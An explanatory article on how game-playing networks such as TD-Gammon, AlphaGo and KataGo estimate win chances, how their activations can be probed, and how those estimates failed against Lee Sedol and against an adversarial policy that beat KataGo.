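# Reading a game-playing network's win estimates and internal activations

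## What a game-playing network predicts and what can be seen inside it

A game-playing neural network takes in a description of a game in progress, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces numbers that help choose the next move. One of these numbers is often a forecast of the result. In chess or Go, it may be the chance of winning from the current position; in a video game, it may be the number of points the player can still expect to collect. The layers in between produce other numbers, called activations, ranging from a few dozen in the smallest networks to millions in large ones. A researcher can record these activations, display them over the board or screen, or change them to see how the play changes.

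Whether a win forecast of 80% reflects confidence, or high activity near a threatened king reflects attention to the threat, depends on how training produced the numbers and what the program does with them. One early backgammon network is small enough to describe almost completely. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained it at the start of the 1990s and named its successors TD-Gammon.

### Inputs, activations and outputs

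Backgammon is a dice race between two players, who move their checkers in opposite directions around 24 locations. Each player has fifteen checkers, and the first to move them all off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker, called a blot, sends it to the bar, and it must start again from there. Two or more of a player's checkers on one location make a "point", where the opponent cannot land.

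Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, described the board to the network with 198 numbers. Of these, 192 represented the men on the board's 24 locations, with four numbers per location for White and four for Black. Three of the four marked one, two or three men, and the fourth counted any beyond three. The other six numbers covered the men on the bar, the men already off the board and whose turn it was. None of the numbers encoded strategy, such as the strength of a blockade.

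These inputs feed a layer of hidden units, 40 in the best network. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₉₈x₁₉₈), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 0.85 gives about 0.70, and a large negative total gives nearly 0. The result is the unit's activation for that position. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every move. An output unit then does the same arithmetic on the hidden activations, and in the simplest version of the system its output is White's probability of winning.

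The policy is the part of an agent that assigns a probability to each possible action. Tesauro's network has no separate output for it. The program lists the legal moves for the dice roll, about 20 on average, runs the network on the position that each would produce, and plays the move with the best forecast for the side to move. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, has one network with two outputs, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) labels the "policy head" and the "value head". The policy head gives a probability for each next move, and the value head gives the value estimate. Researchers also call a value head a critic. "Win estimate" is a looser term that covers any number someone reads off an agent as its forecast of the result.

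### What the value estimate measures

A value estimate is an expected result, meaning the average outcome over all the ways the game might continue, weighted by probability. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives it as v ≈ E[z|s], where s is the position and z is the final result, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The output v therefore lies between −1 and 1, as *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) specifies, and has to be converted to be read as a percentage.

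Where draws cannot happen the conversion is exact. If p is the chance of winning, then v = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and so

p = (v + 1) / 2

A value of 0.4 becomes 0.7, a 70% chance of winning.

When draws are possible, converting the value v to a percentage with (v + 1)/2 does not give the chance of winning. The value is then the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so v = 0 can describe a position that each side wins half the time or one that nobody can win. In the 100-game match that Silver and colleagues ran between AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for an average result of 0.28. The formula converts this to 64%, which is AlphaZero's share of the points if a draw counts as half, but more than double its win rate. The output of the older AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, could be treated as a probability of winning because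 every game was assumed to end in a win or a loss.

A network can avoid the ambiguity by forecasting each outcome separately. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes such a design for three outcomes, in which the program works out a single value afterwards by weighting the reward for each. Tesauro had needed something similar for backgammon, because a player who clears the board before the opponent has removed a single man wins a "gammon", worth double. He proposed four outputs: the probabilities of a plain win for White (p₁), a gammon for White (p₂), a plain win for Black (p₃) and a gammon for Black (p₄). White's expected payoff is then

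p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

Suppose one move leads to plain wins 55% of the time and plain losses 45% of the time, for a payoff of 0.10. Another leads to plain wins 30% of the time, gammons for White 20% of the time and plain losses 50% of the time, for a payoff of 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.20. A program that maximises the payoff picks the second move, even though this lowers the chance of winning from 55% to 50%. The value estimate and the win probability are different quantities here, and a screen that labels one as the other will mislead.

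### Learning a forecast from the next forecast

A game of backgammon between competent players lasts 50 to 60 moves and produces one result. Temporal-difference learning uses every move before that result by comparing each forecast with the next. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) gives the example of a weather forecaster who on Monday predicts a 50% chance of rain for Saturday and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. The conventional method waits until Saturday to learn from Monday's forecast, but the temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like that Monday as soon as the Tuesday forecast is made.

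Take a position that the network rates at 0.60 for White, followed one move later by a position that it rates at 0.70. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

new estimate = 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61

This step does not depend on whether White eventually won. The result is used only at the end of the game, when 1 or 0 replaces the next forecast. Over many games, it gradually affects forecasts for earlier positions, back towards the opening.

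A program that stored one number per position could simply overwrite 0.60 with 0.61. Backgammon has too many positions for that, so Tesauro's network changes its weights instead, by the rule

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the forecast at move t, α is the step size, and the gradient ∇Yₖ lists how much the forecast at an earlier move k would change with a small change in each weight. The factor λ, which Tesauro set to 0.7, shrinks the correction for older positions, so the previous position receives 0.7 of it and the one before that receives 0.49. Since all positions share weights, correcting one forecast also shifts the others, and the new estimate will rarely be exactly 0.61.

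Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for one position towards the estimate for the next, without waiting for the game's result. Sutton illustrates the benefit with a position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time. A player reaches it from a new position and happens to win. Learning from results alone would credit the new position with a win, whereas the temporal-difference rule moves its estimate towards the familiar position's 10% chance of winning. The argument holds only where the later forecast is the better one. Tesauro pointed out that dice can undermine it, since a single roll may change the true chances so much that the next forecast is a poor guide to what the previous one should have been.

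AlphaZero instead trains its value head on the game's final result, minimizing the squared error (z − v)² between the result z and the estimate v. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that independent results are scarce compared with the policy's training targets, which can slow the learning of the value.

### Results against whom?

Both methods predict the results of particular players. *Targeted Search Control* defines AlphaZero's v as the expected outcome "under AlphaZero's current policy", and Tesauro's network likewise estimates the outcome under its own current policy. Both networks learned by self-play, playing both sides of every training game, so each wins exactly half its training games when averaged over the two sides, however well or badly it plays.

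That average can be wrong from the first move against other people. The conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that a larger network, with hand-made strategic features added to its inputs, won 13 of 31 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. That is too few games to measure the gap in skill precisely. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports Robertie's estimate that version 1.0 of the program would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class opponents. By that estimate, a forecast of an even game would overrate the program's prospects by the same amount.

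Other opponents also steer the game into different positions, about which the network may have learned little. Dice reduce this problem because they spread self-play over a wide range of positions. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a self-taught program can settle into a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy whose forecasts still match its results as long as it plays only itself. Researchers later measured failures of this kind in the Go program KataGo, which gave high win estimates in lost positions.

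### What the program does with the number

TD-Gammon chooses each move by its forecast. AlphaZero also uses its value estimate to choose moves, but through a tree search, which simulates many short continuations and averages the value estimates of the positions it reaches. This average, the search win rate, can differ a good deal from the network's output for the current position. AlphaGo also used such a forecast in its search. In a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its win estimate fell eight moves too late.

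Many video-game agents use the value head only in training, so removing it afterwards would not change how they play. The policy picks the actions. When events turn out better than the value head predicted, training makes the preceding actions more likely, and when they turn out worse, less likely. In other agents, the estimate is only for display. The developers of OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game *Dota 2*, added a win probability for people to inspect. An output like this, which is trained but not needed for play, is called an auxiliary head.

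A sudden drop in the win estimate can help explain a move by TD-Gammon or AlphaZero, because these programs use the estimate to choose moves. An estimate from a critic, or one made only for display, isn't used to choose moves, so a drop in it cannot be part of the cause. The drop may still reflect something in the network that also influenced the policy, but showing this requires separate evidence.

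### Good moves from inaccurate forecasts

Strong play does not show that a network's win estimates are accurate, even when the network uses them to choose its moves, because the choice depends only on how the moves rank. Tesauro gave a hypothetical example in 1992 in which move A wins with probability 0.846 and move B with probability 0.840. A network that rates A at 0.842 and B at 0.843 is almost exactly right about both but chooses B, the worse move. A second network that rates A at 0.719 and B at 0.621 underestimates both by much more but still chooses A.

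His trained networks resembled the second case. He could check their forecasts in the last phase of the game, when both sides are only taking men off the board, because a computer can calculate the true chances exactly. The forecasts were typically off by about 10%. Good play often requires telling apart moves that differ by 1% or less, yet the networks still chose well. Tesauro's explanation, set out more fully in 1995, is that the candidate moves all start from one position and so lead to similar boards. The network's estimates for these boards are all off by about the same amount, so the errors cancel when it compares the moves. In the same endings, he found that the forecasts kept getting more accurate throughout training, while the quality of the chosen moves peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then declined.

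Forecast errors no longer cancel when a decision depends on the level of the forecast. Backgammon players may offer to double the stakes, and whether they should offer or accept depends on how far ahead they are. Tesauro handled this by feeding TD-Gammon's forecasts into a separate doubling formula after training, and Robertie counted minor doubling errors among the program's few weaknesses. A spectator who reads a win estimate off a screen also needs the level to be right.

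The usual test of the level is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a calibrated network rates ten positions from ten different games at 70%, it should win about seven of them. Ten games are far too few to judge calibration, since a perfectly calibrated network would still win five or fewer about 15% of the time, so the test needs hundreds of positions at each stated probability. Calibration is also a weaker property than accuracy on each position. If five of the ten positions were certain wins and the other five had a true chance of 40%, the expected total would still be seven wins, and the group would pass even though every forecast was off by 30 percentage points. Tesauro's comparison with exact probabilities was a stricter test, but few games allow it.

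### Looking at the units

The forecast gives the network's overall rating of a position but not the reasons for it, so Tesauro looked for those in the weights. The network played well enough to be worth examining. With no strategic knowledge built in, it won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, while the untrained networks had won about 1%. Tesauro published a diagram showing the weights from the inputs into two of the network's 40 hidden units as a grid of squares. The rows are the 24 locations, with an extra row at the top for the bar, the men off the board and the side to move, and the columns give the number of Black or White men. White squares are positive weights, black squares are negative ones, and larger squares are stronger weights.

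Both units push the forecast towards Black. In the first, the weights for Black's men become steadily more negative as the location number rises, which for Black is the distance from home. Their sum over all of Black's men roughly measures the total distance Black still has to travel. Black men already off the board count in Black's favour, and White men off the board count against. Tesauro called this unit a race-oriented feature detector. The second unit has strong positive weights for Black points in Black's home area and for White men on the bar, weaker positive weights for White blots, and negative weights for White points in Black's home. Tesauro wrote that an experienced player recognises these as the ingredients of a successful attack by Black.

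The weights are good evidence about what makes each unit respond, because they connect directly to the board. But the labels "race" and "attack" are a player's interpretation, and Tesauro chose these two units out of 40. The weights also don't show how much a unit matters in a given position, because the squashing function flattens out at both ends and a unit already near 1 barely responds to more positive input. The method mostly fails in deeper networks, because a unit in the tenth layer has weights into the ninth, and those weights cannot be laid over a board. Researchers studying deeper networks examine the activations instead.

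The simplest way to study an activation is to read it during a game. One could watch the attack unit's output and see it jump when Black hits a blot. A single game can suggest what the unit represents, but the pattern could just as easily be a coincidence. The next step is to record the unit's output over thousands of positions and measure how closely it correlates with a quantity such as the number of White men on the bar.

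A probe extends this from one unit to many. It is a small model that a researcher trains afterwards to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. In a linear probe for a yes-or-no fact, such as "Black is ahead in the race", the prediction is

ŷ = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the researcher fits on labelled positions, and b is a constant. For a quantity such as the size of the lead, one leaves out σ. The network itself stays unchanged, and the test is whether the probe is right on positions that it did not meet during fitting.

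A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. The information may have been just as readable in the input. In backgammon, for example, the racing lead is close to a weighted sum of the 198 numbers that encode the board, so finding it in the hidden units shows very little about what the network learned. For a fair comparison, researchers can run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.

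To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation or a weight and measuring the effect. Setting the attack unit to zero in a position where it is normally high must lower the forecast for Black, because the unit's connections to the outputs favour Black. The move may still stay the same. If the unit is equally active in all the candidate positions, removing it lowers every forecast by a similar amount and leaves their order unchanged. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether an intervention that shifts the win estimate also changes the play. Setting a unit to zero can also create a combination of activations that no real position would produce. Experiments on chess and Sokoban networks reduce that risk with activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with the value it had on another input.

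## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: a win estimate that fell eight moves late

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Lee won game 4. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo made a serious mistake on move 79 of that game. Its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only on move 87.

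Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and receives extra points, called komi, as compensation. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) gives the komi for this match as 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws, so (v + 1)/2 converts a value v exactly to a chance of winning.

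### Training the value network

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Lee faced a later, stronger version, so some of the settings below may have changed by then.

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results, until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. Finally, DeepMind trained a value network, which takes a position and outputs one number, the expected result if the improved policy played both sides to the end.

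Complete human games turned out to be a poor training set for it. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. (Results count as +1 or −1, so a forecast of 0 for every position would score 1.)

DeepMind therefore generated more than 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. For each game, it drew a random move number between 1 and 450, and the human-imitating policy played every move before that one. DeepMind then picked the next move at random from the legal moves, and the improved policy finished the game. The network trained on the position just after the random move, paired with the game's final result. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the memorising had almost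 disappeared.

The value network thus predicts the outcomes of games between two copies of a policy that picks its moves without search. But in Seoul, AlphaGo searched before every move, and its human opponent could find moves that the policy would almost never play.

### From the network to the search win rate

AlphaGo chooses moves with a tree search that it builds up one simulation at a time. For each candidate move a in a position s, the tree stores the number of simulations that have passed through it, N(s, a), their average evaluation, Q(s, a), and a prior probability, P(s, a), from the policy network that imitates human players. Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree, always taking the move with the highest

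Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

The bonus u steers early simulations towards moves that a strong human would probably play. It shrinks each time the search visits a move, so later simulations depend more on the average evaluation. The search picks the opponent's replies by the same rule, using the evaluation from the opponent's side.

When a simulation reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an output v. A much faster and weaker policy also plays the game out to the end, in what programmers call a rollout, and the result z is +1 or −1. The leaf's evaluation is

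V = (1 − λ)v + λz

with λ set to 0.5. The program adds V to the averages of all the moves along the path, and once the search is over it plays the most visited move.

Suppose the value network's outputs below some move average 0.4, a 70% chance of winning, while the rollouts win half the time and so average 0. The search then rates the move at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, or 60%. The same program therefore gives two win estimates for the move, and the value network's is ten points higher than the search's. DeepMind had good reason to mix the two kinds of evaluation, because the mixed version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

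A phrase like "AlphaGo's win rate" is therefore ambiguous. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues separately show the value network's output for each candidate move, the network's outputs averaged over the search tree, and the rollout results averaged over the tree. AlphaGo resigns when the mixture of the two averages, Q, is below −0.8 for the best available move, which corresponds to an estimated win probability below 10%.

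### Game 4: move 78 to move 87

Lee had White in game 4, so AlphaGo made the odd-numbered moves. It held a strong position for the first half of the game. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the middle of the board, a move that the American commentator Michael Redmond called brilliant. AlphaGo replied at K10. Solomon argued in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that L10 would have been a stronger reply. AlphaGo never recovered, and resigned after move 180.

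Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was on move 79 but that it only came to that "realisation" around move 87. He then clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only "the output of #AlphaGo value net", which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016).

So the 70% is the value network's estimate alone, without the rollout results that made up half of AlphaGo's search win rate. Hassabis didn't specify whether it came from a single position or was an average over the search tree, or whether "at move 79" means before or after AlphaGo played that move. He also gave no values for the moves in between, so only two estimates are public, eight moves apart (four by each player).

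At the press conference after the game, he said that the team would go back to Britain and study the statistics to find out what had happened, according to Lee and Park (2017), *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead programmer, said that a program that learns for itself may have gaps in its knowledge, and that DeepMind had needed a player strong enough to find them.

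### Why the estimate stayed high

The explanation most often repeated since then is that AlphaGo's policy network gave Lee's move such a low probability that the search had hardly examined it. The sourcing for this is weak. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a short company history of the program, gives move 78 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played" without mentioning the policy network or the search. The rest comes from a poster called Uberdude in the thread on Lee's wedge, who recalled an interview in which Hassabis put AlphaGo's figure at less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude guessed that this number came from the policy network, and the claim that the search had neglected the move was inferred from that guess.

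The mechanism is plausible. If two replies have the same average evaluation but prior probabilities of 20% and 1 in 10,000, then by the formula for u, the search would visit the likelier one about 2,000 times before trying the other once. But a tiny prior does not always keep a move out of the search. Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game 2, and AlphaGo found and played it. An opponent's reply is harder to find, since it lies a step further down the tree, where fewer simulations reach.

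A bigger problem is that neglecting move 78 could have made the search's estimate too high only before Lee played it. After that, AlphaGo searched from a position that already included the move, so the move's prior probability no longer mattered. AlphaGo would have had little earlier search to reuse, because it keeps only the part of the old tree below the move actually played, and it had barely visited move 78. Another poster in the thread, working from a chart of thinking times, noted that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79. Having little to reuse and searching for the usual time might explain one bad reply, but not eight moves of high value-network output, because that network evaluates only the current position and carries nothing over from earlier searches.

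Aja Huang, another of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the position in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. According to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, his slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, with the refutation too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other was a weakness in the value network from seeing too few similar positions in training. The low prior probability of move 78 was not one of the two causes listed.

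These two causes are hard to separate, because a deep search is only needed when the evaluations of shallower positions are wrong. If move 79 lost the game and the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning afterwards, then the network's estimate was wrong and the search didn't correct it. Huang reported that the newest version answered move 78 correctly. The note-taker had the impression that this came mostly from more training, which could have improved both the policy and value networks, so the fix doesn't show which cause was responsible either.

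Silver later treated such errors as a general problem. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he said the team had collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo suffered from "delusions", which the interviewer described as persistent holes in its evaluation. AlphaZero got all 100 right after enough self-play. This supports the idea that AlphaGo's evaluation was at fault in many positions, though the interview doesn't identify any position from game 4 as one of them.

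It is also unclear how wrong the 70% estimate was. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with the later program KataGo and found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead in the continuation. If so, Lee's wedge had an answer, and a high estimate was reasonable until AlphaGo responded incorrectly. A single loss from 70% is not evidence of bad calibration. The case that the estimate was wrong depends on Hassabis's statement that the mistake came at move 79. AlphaGo's moves 81, 83 and 85 may have done further damage, in which case part of the fall at move 87 reflected those moves rather than late recognition of the earlier mistake.

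Another possibility is that the policy that played the network's training games would usually have missed Lee's follow-up moves. In that case, the 70% win estimate could have been about right for self-play but badly wrong for a game against Lee.

The win estimate failed as a warning, because someone watching only the value network's output would have learned of the trouble eight moves after the mistake. The fall shows when the network's output changed, but finding when the position itself changed would take a stronger program or a careful human analysis. We also can't tell from the 70% estimate why AlphaGo played K10 instead of L10, because that choice depended on how the two moves compared in the search.

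### Game 5: a curve that rose while the commentators disagreed

DeepMind published much fuller figures for the last game. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) reviewed it move by move in *Game 5*, with access to AlphaGo's data. Fan Hui had lost to the program the previous October, and Gu and Zhou are top Chinese professionals. AlphaGo played White this time, at Lee's request.

| Move | AlphaGo's win rate | What had just happened |
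|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | AlphaGo protected a corner after the first skirmish |
| 58 | hardly changed | AlphaGo let a group of its stones die |
| 68 | above 70% | AlphaGo took a large profit along the bottom |
| 80 | 76% | Lee had turned back from the centre to make his stones safe |
| 90 | 84% | Lee's attempt to reduce White's area had backfired |
| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo protected another corner |
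| 144 | 92% | The endgame was about to begin, with AlphaGo slightly ahead |

*DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) describes the figures as the program's real-time assessments. Fan and his co-authors write only "win rate", which could mean the search win rate, the value network's output or the network's average over the tree, so it would be a mistake to plot these numbers on the same axis as Hassabis's 70%.

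At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed its own group on the left, where a different move would have been very severe for Lee. It looked like a repeat of game 4, but Fan Hui checked the data and concluded that AlphaGo was "not confused the way it had been in game 4", since the win rate had barely moved. He still called the choice foolish by human standards, but noted that the dead stones allowed AlphaGo to make a large move at the bottom that would have failed earlier. AlphaGo played that move at 60, and by 68 its win rate had passed 70%.

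Fan Hui's reading may well be right, but the flat curve is poor evidence for it. In game 4 the value network's output also stayed high for a while after a bad move, so during those moves the two games would have looked much the same to anyone following the numbers. What happened next distinguishes them, as does Fan Hui's analysis of why the dead stones were still useful.

The commentators who watched the game without seeing AlphaGo's win estimates were far less certain. According to Google's account, they went back and forth over who was ahead until close to the end, and Redmond found it difficult to say when AlphaGo was ahead or behind. Yet by move 90, 190 moves before Lee resigned, AlphaGo's estimate was 84%. Better judgement by AlphaGo may explain part of the gap, and its win is mild evidence for that. Another part comes from the fact that the percentage measures the chance of winning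 rather than the size of the lead. Lee was only a few points behind late in the endgame, but a small lead can be very safe.

### Giving up points when ahead

DeepMind trained the value network on results of +1 and −1, and its rollouts return the same two numbers, so a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty points in both training and search. Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and can choose between a move that wins by half a point 95% of the time and one that wins by ten points 90% of the time. The values are 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 and 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80, so AlphaGo chooses the first, although a human counting territory would see it give up nine and a half points.

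Trades like this come up naturally in Go. A player with a ten-point lead may have one group that could die if the opponent finds an unlikely sequence. An extra defensive stone gives up points but removes that risk. At move 100 of game 5, AlphaGo chose a solid jump that Fan Hui took as a sign of confidence in the result. A player's win rate can rise while their lead on the board shrinks, so spectators who track only the score will misread such moves as errors.

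The policy depends on accurate win estimates. If the 95% and the 90% are each off by a few points in opposite directions, AlphaGo gives up a safe margin without improving its chance of winning, and even a small mistake later can erase a half-point lead.

Ignoring the margin also affects play from behind, because losing by half a point counts the same as losing by fifty. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, used this to explain why AlphaGo played so badly in game 4 once its estimate had dropped. He singled out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost AlphaGo points or future chances. The search averages over many replies, including some in which the opponent ignores the threat. Suppose a quiet move leaves AlphaGo with a 20% chance of winning, while a threat leaves 15% if Lee answers it and 90% if he doesn't. If a tenth of the simulations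 leave the threat unanswered, its average is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 90 = 22.5%, which is higher than the quiet move's 20% even though the threat is the worse move.

Kierulf was reasoning from how such searches work, without AlphaGo's data. A long enough search should send nearly all its simulations to the correct answer and expose the threat. His explanation does fit the timing, since Hassabis placed the fall at move 87. Kierulf's own program, SmartGo, avoids these desperate moves by adjusting the komi internally until it has a good chance of winning, then playing sensibly for the smaller target in case its opponent makes a mistake. He doubted that AlphaGo could do this, because its value network had learned who wins but not by how much. DeepMind had also trained that network only for a komi of 7.5.

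## KataGo: high win estimates in lost positions

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu that many players use to analyse their games. It learns by self-play, chooses its moves with a tree search and plays far better than any human. But researchers trained a very weak opponent that beat it in 97% of games, and KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. There is much more evidence here than for AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in game 4, because anyone can download KataGo's network and run it on any position. The researchers could therefore repeat the failure thousands of times.

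### Win probability, score and ownership

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a network with several outputs besides the policy. The network gives probabilities for a win, a loss and no result, which some rules allow when positions keep repeating. It also predicts the final margin in points, with a standard deviation, and which player will own each intersection on the board at the end.

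Unlike AlphaGo's search, KataGo's also rewards points, by maximising the average of

u = ±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. Wu set c to 0.4 for most of the training run. Suppose the predicted margin is 5 points and KataGo faces AlphaGo's choice between winning by half a point 95% of the time and winning by ten points 90% of the time. The safer move is worth 0.10 more in the first term. If we ignore the uncertainty in the margins, the ten-point move is worth 0.4 × (2/π) × (arctan(5/19) − arctan(−4.5/19)) ≈ 0.12 more in the second term, so KataGo would choose it. Wu wanted this behaviour partly because it makes the program more useful to people studying their games.

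The ownership output is an auxiliary head, added to speed up training. Wu attributes the benefit to the finished board, which shows which region the network misjudged, whereas a loss alone shows only that something was wrong. In shorter test runs without the ownership and score targets, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

The ownership map gives each point a number between +1, which means the network predicts that the player whose turn it is will own the point, and −1, which means it predicts that the opponent will. If one player must end up owning the point, the number converts to a probability in the same way as a value estimate, so 0.8 means a 90% chance that the player whose turn it is will own it. Players often look first at the points under the stones. If the map assigns the point under a white stone to Black, the network predicts that Black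 will capture that stone. A number near 0 is harder to interpret because it can mark either a fight that either player could win or a point that neither will own.

The map also shows where the expected margin comes from. Under the rules KataGo trains on, each point a player occupies or surrounds at the end of the game counts as one, so the sum of the map, adjusted for komi, should roughly match the predicted margin. If a group of twelve stones goes from +0.9 to −0.9, its owner's margin falls by 12 × 1.8 = 21.6 points, not counting the territory around it. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) argues that people find points easier to use than win rates, because a small mistake can shift the win rate a lot, while the loss of one point is easy to picture.

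*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by how much KataGo's ownership map changes after trial moves. The pattern of tension stayed much the same when the search for each map increased from 20 to 200 visits (simulations). The maps could still be wrong, because an error in the network itself could persist despite the extra search.

### An opponent that beginners can beat

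A Go group is a set of connected stones, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty point the group encloses. A group with two eyes is alive, meaning the opponent can never capture it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program purely to beat KataGo. Its network started from random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side's moves. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan for the moves KataGo would play, even bad ones. As the adversary improved, the researchers matched it against later KataGo checkpoints, then against KataGo with more search. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

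The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule against early passes and trained a new adversary. This one leaves a small, apparently dead group for KataGo to surround, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it.

| KataGo's search per move | Rule against early passes | Games | Adversary's win rate |
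|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. More search clearly helps, though 50 games are too few to tell whether the fall from 82% to 72% is real.

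The adversary plays at a beginner's level. Its rank on a public Go server was about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It beats KataGo only by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert on the team learned to do the same by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

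### The estimate before the capture

In one game that the expert analysed in detail, KataGo played Black with 1,600 search visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's win estimate passed 90% before move 10. At move 74 the adversary began to surround the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found. After that, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

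KataGo's win estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a game like this and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it first swung up and down, as it did between moves 248 and 272 of one randomly chosen game, during a ko (a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a stone). The adversary's win estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

For most of the game, though, KataGo's position was not lost. To find out when it became lost, the expert took 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with less search and 25 against KataGo with 10 million visits, and counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the first group and 8.4 in the second. The high estimate was therefore wrong about the result under correct play for only a handful of moves, but it was wrong about the result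 of the actual game almost from the start, because KataGo was going to miss its chances against this opponent.

The ownership map probably would not have shown that the ring was in danger. The ring is worth dozens of points, so a network that gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning is most likely also predicting that KataGo will keep it.

More search corrects some of these errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games against an older adversary, each the last point at which KataGo could still win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The final adversary set traps that take more search to detect. In five positions from games it won against KataGo playing at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

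### Why average calibration can hide the failure

Suppose we collect 1,000 positions from ordinary games that KataGo rates at 99%, and it goes on to win 990 of them. The ratings are perfectly calibrated on this sample. Now add 50 positions with doomed rings, also rated 99%. The observed rate becomes

990 / 1,050 = 94.3%

The rating is wrong in every added position, but the win rate drops by less than five points, which looks like mild overconfidence. Fifty is also a high number to add, because such rings are very rare in normal play. If we add one lost position to 10,000 ordinary ones, of which KataGo won 9,900, the rate falls from 99% to 98.99%, which is too small a drop to notice.

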